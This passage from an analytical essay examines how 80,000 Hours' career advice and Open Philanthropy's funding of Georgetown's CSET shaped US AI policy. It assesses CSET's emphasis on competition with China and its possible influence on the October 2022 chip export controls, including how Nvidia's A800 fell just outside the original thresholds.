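80,000 Hours also warned that people entering AI policy could do harm by pushing for a bad policy, mishandling confidential information, or damaging the reputation of others in a small community such as effective altruism. It said that some kinds of government involvement might make a race to the bottom worse. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, raised a similar worry with 80,000 Hours in July 2023. He suggested that national security officials who come to see AI as a powerful weapon may want to have the most of it instead of limiting it. An expert who convinces officials that AI matters cannot control how they respond.

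The charity's current career review, *AI policy in the US government*, rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in this career than in most other governance careers. One reason is that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. Muehlhauser was cautious about backing specific laws for similar reasons, but the review treats them as a drawback of a career that his strategy encouraged.

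### What career capital buys, and what it costs

Career capital is attractive when nobody knows where the important decisions will happen, because contacts, credentials and a feel for how policy works would be useful in Congress, the Commerce Department or the Pentagon. In *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025 and updated since, 80,000 Hours recommends building this capital early and then "cashing it out" when a policy window opens. Its example is COVID-19. Anyone who started learning about biosecurity in March 2020 would have been too late, but long-time specialists became trusted advisers almost overnight.

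The obvious drawback of training first is that it takes time. In early 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its main focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, and it has published an argument that AGI could arrive by 2030. On that view, a PhD is not worth the time for most people going into policy, since it can take six years or more. In the 2025 article, 80,000 Hours advises readers who expect the key decisions within three to five years to consider shorter degrees, fellowships and congressional offices, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It still favours some preparation for most people, unless they are confident that AGI will arrive by about 2027.

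A less obvious risk is that the job may change the person who takes it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in an interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, that years spent accumulating credentials inside an institution warp people's minds. "You will just not be the same person at the end," he said. He was talking mainly about companies and offered no data, but people in government face similar pressures. 80,000 Hours itself warns that officials may have to carry out plans they disagree with, and that senior ones spend most of their time on matters other than AI. Some of this change is learning, as when a newcomer finds out why a favourite proposal would never work. But anyone, including the newcomer, would find it hard to tell how much of a change of mind came from evidence and how much from wanting to fit in.

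80,000 Hours thinks political appointees probably have the most influence over AI policy, but they usually leave when the other party wins the White House, and having served one party can rule them out of jobs under the other. Even a political donation can rule out some jobs. Career civil servants keep their jobs but take much longer to rise. The value of credentials also varies between administrations. Under President Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term. A field whose people all attended the same universities and worked for the same party could lose most of its access to government in one election.

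### Klein's objection

In the 2023 interview, Klein mainly complained that people terrified of AI had made little effort to get to know the people who would regulate it. When he asked them about Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, they would ask who she was. They had not read the speech in which Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, set out his plans for AI. Policymakers meanwhile relied on the people building the technology, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

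Klein thought a policy window would probably open after some accident, and that the ideas Congress then took up would need to come from a source lawmakers trusted and knew personally. In his view, only about seven people in Congress really matter on most issues. A small organisation could become such a source. Klein recalled a cryptocurrency non-profit with perhaps six or twelve staff that suddenly became important when Congress began fighting over crypto, because it had spent years getting to know people in Washington.

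His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, largely agreed. Wiblin said that until recently most people worried about AI had expected mainstream politics to take no significant interest in it, an expectation he now considered "a massive blunder". Klein, less charitably, suspected that they preferred San Francisco, where the exciting work was, and he found it odd that so many of them were helping to build the systems they feared.

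Neither man mentioned that 80,000 Hours had published Bowerman's opposite prediction four years earlier, or that in its own guide, revised that same month, it still advised readers to choose a job at an AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. Career advice may explain some of what puzzled Klein, along with pessimism and the appeal of living in San Francisco.

Klein made an exception for CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and cited Schumer's choice to speak there as evidence that funding it had been worthwhile. Wiblin noted in a correction added to the recording that Schumer had spoken at CSIS, a different think tank with a similar name. The correction removes Klein's example, but not his point that CSET had been doing the work. His broader complaint of neglect rests on conversations with friends and sources, but he knew both Washington and the AI safety community well, and Wiblin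 did not dispute it.

The objection is compatible with capacity-building. Klein thought the field had done too much of its preparation in the wrong city, but he also wanted more institutions, expertise and trusted advisers, and described the moment as a "foundation-building phase".

### How the advice changed, and the place of advocacy

The 2023 revision was already more urgent than the 2019 text. 80,000 Hours removed the words "one day" from the sentence about jobs that might let people work on AI policy, cut the remark about governments' lack of engagement, and added quotations from Biden and Schumer about the need to act on AI. It now suggested that experience directly related to AI or emerging technology might help, though it still accepted less relevant jobs as preparation. It mentioned advocacy organisations as places where people might work at some point, but none of its seven ranked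 routes included working at one.

By November 2025, 80,000 Hours had added advocacy organisations to its list of five kinds of institution worth considering, grouping them with think tanks. The other four were the White House, federal agencies, Congress and state governments. In 2026 it published a separate career review, *AI safety advocacy*. It rates advocacy "sometimes recommended", one step below government work, which it rates "recommended". The difference is small in practice, since government work could be the best option for people who are well suited to it, and advocacy for people who fit it especially well.

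80,000 Hours gives reasons for advocacy that are much like Klein's. It calls advocacy neglected, citing a survey in which AI safety leaders named it the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." Advocacy groups sometimes struggle to hire, partly because advocates have no established fellowships or training programmes like those for researchers. This is roughly what one would expect after funders spent years paying for researchers and placements.

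The older strategy did, however, give people government experience that advocacy groups can use. According to the same review, the best preparation for advocacy is working as a staffer in the executive branch, Congress or a state official's office, and moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than the reverse.

### How many readers entered policy work

There seems to be no public count of how many people entered US AI policy because of this advice. 80,000 Hours tracks "plan changes", cases where its help led someone to a higher-impact career, and scores them by how much extra good it expects its help to do. Its December 2018 review, written just before Bowerman's article, lists 133 changes scored at 10 and 20 scored at 100 since tracking began. It gives no total for policy. In the same review, 80,000 Hours described its specialist AI policy advising as an experiment with only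 preliminary results.

80,000 Hours held 1,317 advising calls in 2024 and knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity that year through its job board. Its headhunting service has contributed to about 24 placements since 2023. Like the earlier figures, its review of this period does not show how many of these were in US AI policy.

The 2018 review describes two people who went into AI policy, neither of whom had taken a government job. One was a Harvard law student who had worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and planned to join OpenAI. 80,000 Hours thought it quite unlikely that the student would have taken this path without its advice. The other was Michael Page, a former lawyer who had donated part of his income. He estimated that because of 80,000 Hours, he moved into direct work two years earlier than he otherwise would have. He advised OpenAI on policy and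 ethics, then became a research fellow at CSET.

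## Georgetown's CSET, the largest early bet

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Page ended up, opened in early 2019 at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Georgetown announced it as the largest centre in the country for AI and policy. Matheny said it would start with AI because demand for policy analysis had "grown much faster than the supply". So officials were already asking about AI in 2019, at least about its effects on security, though 80,000 Hours saw little sign that they cared about the more speculative long-term risks.

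### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow if research kept advancing quickly. Whether that action did good or harm would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to have well-informed advisers.

Open Philanthropy also worried that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make some risks from AI much worse, including arms races and crises in which a country strikes first for fear of losing the chance. It took this worry from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. Danzig argued that people in national security often care too much about technological superiority, which is different from security. A country far ahead of its rivals can still have accidents. It can also suffer from what he called emergent effects, which appear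 only when many parts of a system interact; his example was the First World War.

CSET was meant to bring these concerns to officials who mostly thought about staying ahead, so it needed people those officials would listen to. Five of the eight founding staff and fellows Open Philanthropy named had held government posts. William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy and had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. Open Philanthropy was paying for people who already had standing, as well as for training new ones, which was a different approach from the one 80,000 Hours was recommending to graduates that same month.

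Matheny was the most important factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund CSET. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support without him. It checked his reputation in confidential conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking. It also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible.

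Its other reservations were about timing and the difficulty of starting anything new. So little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might not yet be possible. By drawing attention to the subject, CSET could also help bring about heavy government involvement, especially regulation, that came too early and did harm.

Open Philanthropy did not mention the danger that officials in Washington would use the centre's work to pursue superiority more effectively. It had just argued that this pursuit could make AI more dangerous. The first goal of the centre it was about to fund was to assess technology around the world, especially in countries that interested US policymakers.

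### The money, before and after Matheny

Matheny was still in charge in January 2021, when Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*. By August he had left for the White House and Dewey Murdick, the centre's first director of data science, had replaced him. That month Open Philanthropy recommended $38.9 million more over three years. It presumably approved of the new leadership, but its short public note on the grant does not discuss the change.

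The three grants total $101.9 million, which CSET expected to cover 2019 to 2025, or roughly $15 million a year. Murdick said this kind of funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. In an interview for *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, he called the first grant "basically a risk" and the new one "a huge tangible validation". The new grant was a sign that the funder was pleased, but the same funder had made the first grant, so its approval is not independent evidence that the first grant had succeeded.

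CSET also depended heavily on that one funder. CSET (2023) listed Open Philanthropy as having given more than $100 million. The upper limits of the other donors' donation bands on that list add up to about $22 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied at least four fifths of the money.

Open Philanthropy was not among the donors CSET (2026) thanked for 2025, although CSET may still have been spending the earlier grants. The largest gifts that year, of at least $1 million each, came from Craig Falls and Google.org. Apple, the defence contractor Leidos and the chipmaker Nvidia gave much less. Nvidia's gift was under $15,000, too little to buy much influence, but unlike Open Philanthropy, which had no products to sell, Nvidia sells the chips whose export to China CSET studies.

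The centre has also shrunk somewhat. It had 63 full-time staff in 2023, and CSET's *Our Team* listed about 49 people in mid-2026, not counting non-resident fellows and a Georgetown affiliate. Toner took over from Murdick as interim director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and has since taken the post permanently.

### How CSET worked

CSET's *Funding Policy* states that the centre does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions, though its researchers may say which actions they think would promote security. In a letter about its work in 2022, CSET noted that the Biden administration had widened visa and work rules for people with technical skills, and that CSET researchers had recommended this in 2019 and 2020. Most people would call that influencing policy, but it was not lobbying in the tax sense, because the administration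 made the changes without new legislation.

CSET could offer officials material they would have had trouble getting elsewhere. By the end of 2023, its translators had put 510 documents into English, most of them from Chinese, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan. Only 192 of the translations were public. The translation service also took requests from outside CSET, so some of the rest presumably went directly to the people who requested them. The data team collected information on a scale that few policy researchers could manage alone. For one 2025 report, analysts reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards to identify which companies were selling AI to the military.

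In 2023 CSET published more than 50 reports and a similar number of blog posts and commentaries. It also gave more than 300 briefings, and its researchers testified eight times. In CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Murdick again counted hundreds of briefings, this time to industry leaders as well as officials. With about six briefings for every report, CSET fits Dafoe's field-building model fairly well. Researchers had papers to bring to meetings, where officials got to know someone they could call later.

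CSET got a chance to use these contacts when ChatGPT came out. Its researchers had published a study of AI-written disinformation in May 2021, a year and a half earlier. In early 2023 they briefed congressional and executive officials on the new systems, and in June Murdick testified before the House Science Committee. This was close to what the funders had hoped for, because the people and some of the research were in place before most politicians became interested. But disinformation was fairly different from the accidents and arms races that had motivated the grant.

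### Who went into government

Several of CSET's people moved to the White House under President Biden:

- Jason Matheny left in 2021 for two posts at once, as CSET announced. He oversaw national security matters as a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and he coordinated work on technology at the National Security Council.
- Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security early in the administration.
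- Saif Khan, who wrote several of CSET's early papers on chips, became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council.
- Ben Buchanan, a member of the founding team, joined the White House staff and later became Biden's special adviser on AI.

By August 2021, former CSET staff were also working in Congress, and in 2022 four of its researchers began one-year fellowships in government departments such as State, Defense and Commerce. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked on its reports by 2021.

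The White House moves were concentrated in a few offices that dealt with technology and national security, where Muehlhauser had guessed many of the key decisions about AI would be made. It is much less clear how far CSET was responsible for the moves. Matheny would have been an obvious candidate for a senior post anyway, since he had been a senior intelligence official before CSET existed and sat on the commission on AI and national security that Congress had already created.

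More plausibly, CSET gave these people a place to work on AI together while they were out of government, so they arrived with shared research and colleagues they knew. It probably helped the careers of students and junior analysts more, since they had no such reputation to begin with. CSET doesn't publish figures on where they all went.

Open Philanthropy had named Matheny's departure as a reason to reconsider the grant, yet sending a trusted expert to the White House was just what a centre like this was supposed to do. This is an awkward feature of the strategy, because the more often the centre succeeds, the more often it has to replace its best people. Open Philanthropy continued to back Matheny after he became president of the think tank RAND, giving RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

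All four men on the list served a Democratic president, but CSET kept its access after the Republicans won the White House in 2024. In October 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at CSET's conference on Chinese AI. That month CSET also launched an advisory board whose members include Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce in the Biden administration.

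### Safety and competition with China

Moolenaar's speech points to the main criticism of CSET when judged by its original purpose. Open Philanthropy funded the centre out of concern about accidents and arms races, but CSET may have spent most of its effort helping the United States compete with China.

CSET's categories partly support this. In 2023 it had five lines of research, and only one, Assessment, was mainly about how AI systems fail and how testing, standards or regulation might prevent failures. The others covered the use of AI by the United States and its allies, the AI workforce, American competitiveness, and how countries such as China acquire and develop technology. Some of this work also touches on safety, so safety's share of the research is not simply one fifth. For example, researchers on military AI have studied automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much.

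CSET's annual report for 2023 lists testimony at six hearings before congressional committees or the commission that advises Congress on China. Two were mainly about China, three were about AI policy more broadly, and one was about North Korea. Its next two annual reports list five more hearings, four of them mainly about China. According to CSET, Toner appeared at another in April 2026, on Chinese theft of American innovation. The numbers are small, and committees choose the subjects of their hearings, so the mix of topics reflects Congress's interests at least as much as CSET's.

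The framing of CSET's work has moved in the same direction. CSET called its first spring symposium, in April 2025, *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. Its governance researchers, who work closest to regulation and safety, described their progress that year as raising CSET's profile on the overlap between AI governance and international competition. In August 2026 CSET published *Outpaced*, on how to get secure American technology to the armed forces faster.

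Competition was in CSET's plan from the start, however, so its work on the subject does not mean it abandoned its mission. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, records that the centre meant to spend its first two years on security and AI, "particularly on national competitiveness". This did not put off the effective altruism movement. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made CSET one of four organisations it recommended in its report on safeguarding the long-term future.

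CSET also kept doing work that is plainly about safety. In July 2023 its researchers proposed a way to define and classify harm from AI systems, and held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced models. Its grants programme funds technical research on questions such as how to ensure that general-purpose AI systems operate as intended. In 2024 one grantee, the non-profit OpenMined, worked with Anthropic and the UK government to test a method that lets outsiders examine a company's model without exposing its secrets.

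CSET answers the criticism by saying that its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions, and policymakers were asking about China. An adviser who ignored those questions would soon lose their attention on other subjects too. CSET kept its access under a Republican Congress, which fits this argument, since concern about China is one of the few things both parties agree on.

CSET's defenders can also point out that accurate information about a rival may calm a race. Danzig criticised people who equate being ahead with being safe, and such people often act on exaggerated fears. In 2024 the CSET researcher Sam Bresnick described serious technological obstacles to China's plans for military AI. In July 2022 the centre warned that earlier American attempts to cut off trade in satellite technology without allies had backfired. But that warning was about damage to American competitiveness,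 so it would have persuaded officials without making them more worried about accidents.

Other CSET work could easily have the opposite effect. CSET says its team on foreign technology spent 2025 raising the alarm about China's "aggressive pursuit of artificial general intelligence". Officials ought to know this if it is accurate, but they may well respond by moving faster, and CSET has no control over that.

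How much harm this could do depends on what Washington would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy made its grant because officials were already preoccupied with superiority, so CSET is unlikely to have created that preoccupation. It more likely helped officials compete with better information, and possibly more effectively. The most important test of this is CSET's early chip papers, which people often connect with the October 2022 export controls.

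CSET does not seem to have caused premature regulation, the harm that Open Philanthropy had listed. For 2022, the centre claimed as results wider visa rules, subsidies for chipmaking and a federal ban on new sales of certain communications equipment. In 2023 it added an executive order on American investment in Chinese technology. None of these placed safety duties on AI developers.

The centre may now be moving a little closer to the original concern. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on automating AI research, a subject that Toner described as central among AI insiders but largely absent from policy conversations. CSET was raising this danger before officials had asked about it. Toner has made the security and governance of the most advanced AI one of four priorities for 2026, though analysis of American and Chinese technology is still first on her list.

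## The October 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. By then two former CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra, were working on technology at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Khan had been publishing proposals on chip controls since 2019. The rule is an awkward example of the benefits of preparing experts early, though probably the first one a supporter of that strategy would cite, because its best-known measure, a ban on selling these chips to anyone in China, went against Khan's recommendations.

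### What the rule restricted

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods or technology abroad. Until 2022, American controls on Chinese computing mostly targeted named organisations, which Commerce puts on its Entity List, or sales that the exporter knew were for military use. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to the whole country. It had four main parts:

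- Sellers needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to any buyer in China, and officials would normally refuse. This included chips that foreign factories made with certain American technology or software.
- Sellers needed a licence for newly listed chipmaking machines. They also needed one for any other item under US export rules if they knew that an advanced Chinese chip factory would use it to develop or produce chips.
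- Sellers needed a licence for chips and computer parts going into a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet.
- "US persons", such as American citizens and companies, needed a licence to supply or service equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories, even if the equipment itself was outside US jurisdiction.

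A factory counted as advanced if it made processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. (Smaller numbers mean smaller transistors and better chips.) Factories making the latest memory chips also counted, with a separate threshold for each of the two main types.

Commerce expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, roughly 1,600 of them for AI chips and related products. It justified the rule on military and human rights grounds, arguing that Chinese organisations were using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens. It did not cite accidents with advanced AI, one of the dangers that had led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET.

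### The chip test in numbers

The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting its working memory, and had a processing score of at least 4,800. Commerce calculated the score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. A chip can usually perform more operations when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying by length makes the scores of different kinds of chip roughly comparable. In Commerce's example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800.

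Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$$

The chip was 4% above the processing limit and exactly at the link-speed limit of 600 gigabytes a second. The fit is so close that officials almost certainly had this chip in mind.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing score of 4,992 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The chip met only one of the rule's two conditions for requiring a licence, so Nvidia could sell it in China without one. The rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to reach 600 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia stressed in a statement carried by The Express Tribune that the A800 could not be. Nvidia had started producing the A800 in the third quarter of 2022, so it was ready almost as soon as the rule was. According to Fortune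 (2023), the company did the same with its newer H100, selling a version with slower data transfer called the H800.

The slower link hindered training less than regulators had assumed. Companies train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave some chips idle. But each A800 still calculated as fast as an A100, and engineers can reduce the idle time by arranging the work differently. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips the original rule did not cover were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

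In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and the A800, with 4,992, now needed one. Commerce also added a second test based on performance density, which is roughly the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

The density limit was there to stop companies from buying a larger number of small chips instead. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres:

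$$\frac{4{,}992}{826} \approx 6.04$$

If Nvidia had split the design into two chips, each would have scored 2,496, well below the processing limit of 4,800. But each would also have had half the area, so the density would have stayed at 6.04 and both would still have needed a licence. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density limit would catch the A800 and H800, although the A800 was over the processing limit anyway.

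Commerce closed other loopholes at the same time. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated. It also extended the controls to other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), sellers of chips just below the limits had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Commerce exempted chips for consumer products.

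The A800 weakens the claim that the 2022 rule reflected unusual technical expertise. A chip company found the gap in the rule within weeks, and Commerce took a year to close it. Officials may have accepted the gap to limit the damage to ordinary trade, but the rule's test still did not work the first time, despite the specialists in the White House.

### What the CSET authors had proposed

In December 2019, Khan published a CSET paper on keeping the American and allied lead in AI chips. His CSET colleague Carrick Flynn, whose later congressional campaign came up in the Long-Term Future Fund dispute, published recommendations on export controls for AI in February 2020. That April, the two summarised their case for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

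In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or keep advanced chip factories if the governments of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell it the equipment. A leading factory costs more than $10 billion, and as much as 80% of that goes on equipment. Companies in the three countries sold over 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, while China made about 2%. The Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon.

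They wanted the three countries to stop licensing lithography machines that could make chips of 45 nanometres or smaller, and to tighten controls on other equipment those countries dominated. They estimated that Chinese companies' share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. After adjusting for quality by giving more weight to advanced chips, they estimated a fall from 3% to 0.2%.

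This was a calculation of what would happen if the policy worked, rather than a forecast. It assumed that Chinese companies could not maintain their existing machines without foreign help, and would lose all their capacity at 45 nanometres and below as those machines wore out. Khan and Flynn thought this reasonable because repairs are difficult and expensive.

Khan and Flynn wrote that the democracies "should export chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes" but refuse to supply the military and the security services that monitor citizens. If China could not buy foreign chips, its companies would buy from Chinese factories, and the extra business would help those factories catch up. In a note, they warned that controls on chips might be inadvisable until strict controls on equipment had limited China's capacity.

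Equipment controls would come first and keep China dependent on imported chips. The exporting countries could then use that dependence to refuse particular buyers or uses. CSET's later paper *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also aimed to keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips. It argued that control over production would let democracies ensure that the technologies using these chips were developed "safely and ethically". This connects the proposal to the worries that had led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET, although neither paper explains in much detail how a chip supplier would make a Chinese AI developer more careful.

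### The rule beside the proposal

| Subject | The 2020 proposal | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use; refuse military and surveillance users | Require a licence for every buyer in China and normally refuse |
| Chipmaking equipment | Normally refuse key machines, with priority for lithography at 45 nanometres and below | Normally refuse items for Chinese factories making processors at 16/14 nanometres and below, or advanced memory |
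| Foreign-owned factories in China | Perhaps supply existing factories but refuse upgrades | Decide case by case for companies from the US and listed partner countries |
| Repairs and expertise | Use controls to cut off repair services and foreign specialists | Require US persons to get a licence to supply or service equipment |
| Allies | Act with Japan and the Netherlands | Act alone at first |
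| Supercomputers | Name them as one use of advanced chips | Restrict parts for them directly |

Khan and Flynn's proposal and the October 2022 controls are most alike on equipment. Both rely on China's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, and both make denial the default for export licenses. The restriction on US persons also fits the proposal well. Khan and Flynn had pointed to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that halted production after the United States restricted it in 2018 and foreign equipment companies withdrew their support staff. Commerce went further in 2022 by prohibiting US persons from doing such support work at a whole class of factories.

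Commerce was more cautious about transistor size than Khan and Flynn. Using 2019 data, Khan and Flynn counted eight Chinese chipmakers that could make chips at 45 nanometres or below, or planned to, but only one at 16 nanometres or below. Their proposal would have affected much of the Chinese industry, while the 2022 rule's limit for processors was aimed at its most advanced part.

The chip ban departed from their advice. They had worried that China would respond by making its own chips, and the rule partly addressed this by restricting chipmaking equipment at the same time. But they had advised restricting chips only after equipment controls had succeeded, and on 7 October those controls had only just begun. Commerce was also acting without Japan and the Netherlands, which had not yet joined. CSET had warned that July about the risk of acting without allies.

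Commerce argued that it is hard to refuse only military buyers because the Chinese government deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, a policy known as military-civil fusion. If sellers cannot find out where a product will end up, the selective controls that Khan and Flynn wanted will let some products reach the military. Commerce also argued against delay, writing in 2023 that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile supercomputer parts.

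Khan may have changed his mind. He wrote his papers before he entered government, and as an official he could see intelligence and hear from colleagues he had not had access to at CSET. Dafoe argued for funding experts because they can adapt when circumstances change, so a difference between an adviser's old paper and a new rule does not prove that the adviser had no influence. But this makes the claim of influence very hard to test, because almost any rule would confirm it if agreement with the papers counts as evidence of influence and disagreement counts as learning.

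### Signs of influence

The best evidence that Khan and Chhabra played a part in the rule is that both were directors for technology at the council. It would be surprising if they had not been involved in a major rule on chips and China. Khan was also unusually well suited to work on it. Besides his papers on export controls, he had co-written a CSET guide to how AI chips work and why they matter.

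Few people had that knowledge. Writing the rule required deciding how to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths and how to treat several kinds of memory. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained to Commerce that only a small group of experts in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand it. Commerce disagreed but simplified the chip test. Without someone like Khan, the White House could have asked other specialists for help, but it might have taken longer or settled for a cruder rule.

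A second route was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and on which Matheny sat. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in advanced chips. It also recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands align their controls and normally refuse China licences for advanced lithography machines, which was very close to what Khan and Flynn had proposed. The commission gave the idea much more standing than a think-tank paper could, because Congress had asked for its advice. But Matheny was one of 15 commissioners, the chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and most of the others had no known link to CSET's funders. The commission also did not recommend a nationwide ban on chip sales to China.

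Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, went beyond the commission in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The rule came three weeks later. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, linked it to the approach Sullivan had previewed.

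Sullivan's aim explains the chip ban better than the CSET papers do. Wanting China to remain a dependent customer is a reason to keep selling it chips, while wanting the largest possible lead is a reason to keep every powerful chip from Chinese AI developers. Sullivan was Khan's and Chhabra's boss, and they may well have helped persuade him. But he was also a senior foreign-policy adviser with views of his own, and his speech alone doesn't show who influenced whom.

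The timing offers some further support. Commerce issued the rule almost two months before the release of ChatGPT, when few politicians thought much about the chips used to train AI models. GZERO (2024) describes the trade war with China as starting in earnest under President Trump, then expanding and focusing on AI under Biden. People who already believed that computing power would decide who led in AI could have helped cause this shift. The funders' preparation looks most useful here, because officials who learned about AI from ChatGPT would have started too late to influence the rule.

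No document or first-hand public account shows that a particular clause came from Khan or Chhabra. One person told Commerce that, shortly after publication, its staff had not seemed ready to advise the public. This might suggest that the White House was driving the policy, but it might equally mean that Commerce had been in a hurry.

### Controls that came before them

Much of the policy was older than CSET. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it had used American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were supporting nuclear weapons work. The 2022 rule applied the same reasoning to more kinds of computing and tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including that university.

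The first Trump administration then developed most of the methods:

- In 2018 it restricted Fujian Jinhua, and showed that a modern chip factory could stop working without foreign support.
- In 2019 it put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, and in 2020 it restricted sales to Huawei of foreign-made chips that depended on American technology.
- It pressed the Dutch government over ASML's most advanced machines, and the Dutch decided not to renew the company's licence to ship one to China.
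- In December 2020 it put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and made refusal the normal answer for equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometres and below.

The measures against Jinhua and the first ones against Huawei came before Khan's earliest chip paper. Khan and Flynn called the Dutch decision a "commendable start" to their approach, so they were partly urging the government to extend what it was already doing. CSET's work was available by the time of the SMIC decision and may have influenced it. If so, that would also be a success for CSET, but an earlier and smaller one, under a president whose staff did not include Khan or Chhabra.

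The US campaign against Huawei is the closest precedent for the AI chip controls. Because Taiwanese and South Korean companies were making the most advanced chips, stopping exports from US territory was not enough, so the United States claimed authority over foreign products made with American technology or software. The Commerce Department claimed the same authority in 2022 and broadened it. The Diplomat's *Chip War* (2022) treats the Huawei campaign as a first demonstration of many techniques that Washington later used on a larger scale. TIME likewise describes Biden as intensifying a policy from Trump's first term.

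The facts Khan and Flynn relied on were also public. They took capacity figures from the industry association SEMI and Chinese subsidy figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and they cited several studies by staff of the US International Trade Commission. Their contribution was to combine this material into a proposal, which is useful to a busy official but which other analysts could have done.

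The rule was not the work of two White House staff members alone. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approved the changes for the 28 listed organisations. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had to put the policy into effect and defend it. Estevez joined CSET's advisory board only in 2025, so his seat there is not evidence that CSET influenced the rule.

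*Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) describes strategic competition, with an eye towards coexistence, as the heart of Biden's approach. An administration with that approach would have looked hard at chips whoever was on its staff. Congress also wanted it to. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties cheered the controls, and Republican lawmakers wanted more. Different officials under a president of either party would have faced much the same pressure.

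The chip restrictions had in effect started before October. In late August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia disclosed that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales was at risk. Commerce can impose such a requirement by letter, without first writing a general rule. Anyone explaining who set the timing therefore has to account for a decision that officials had reached by August, several weeks before Sullivan's speech.

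### The charge of driving a new cold war

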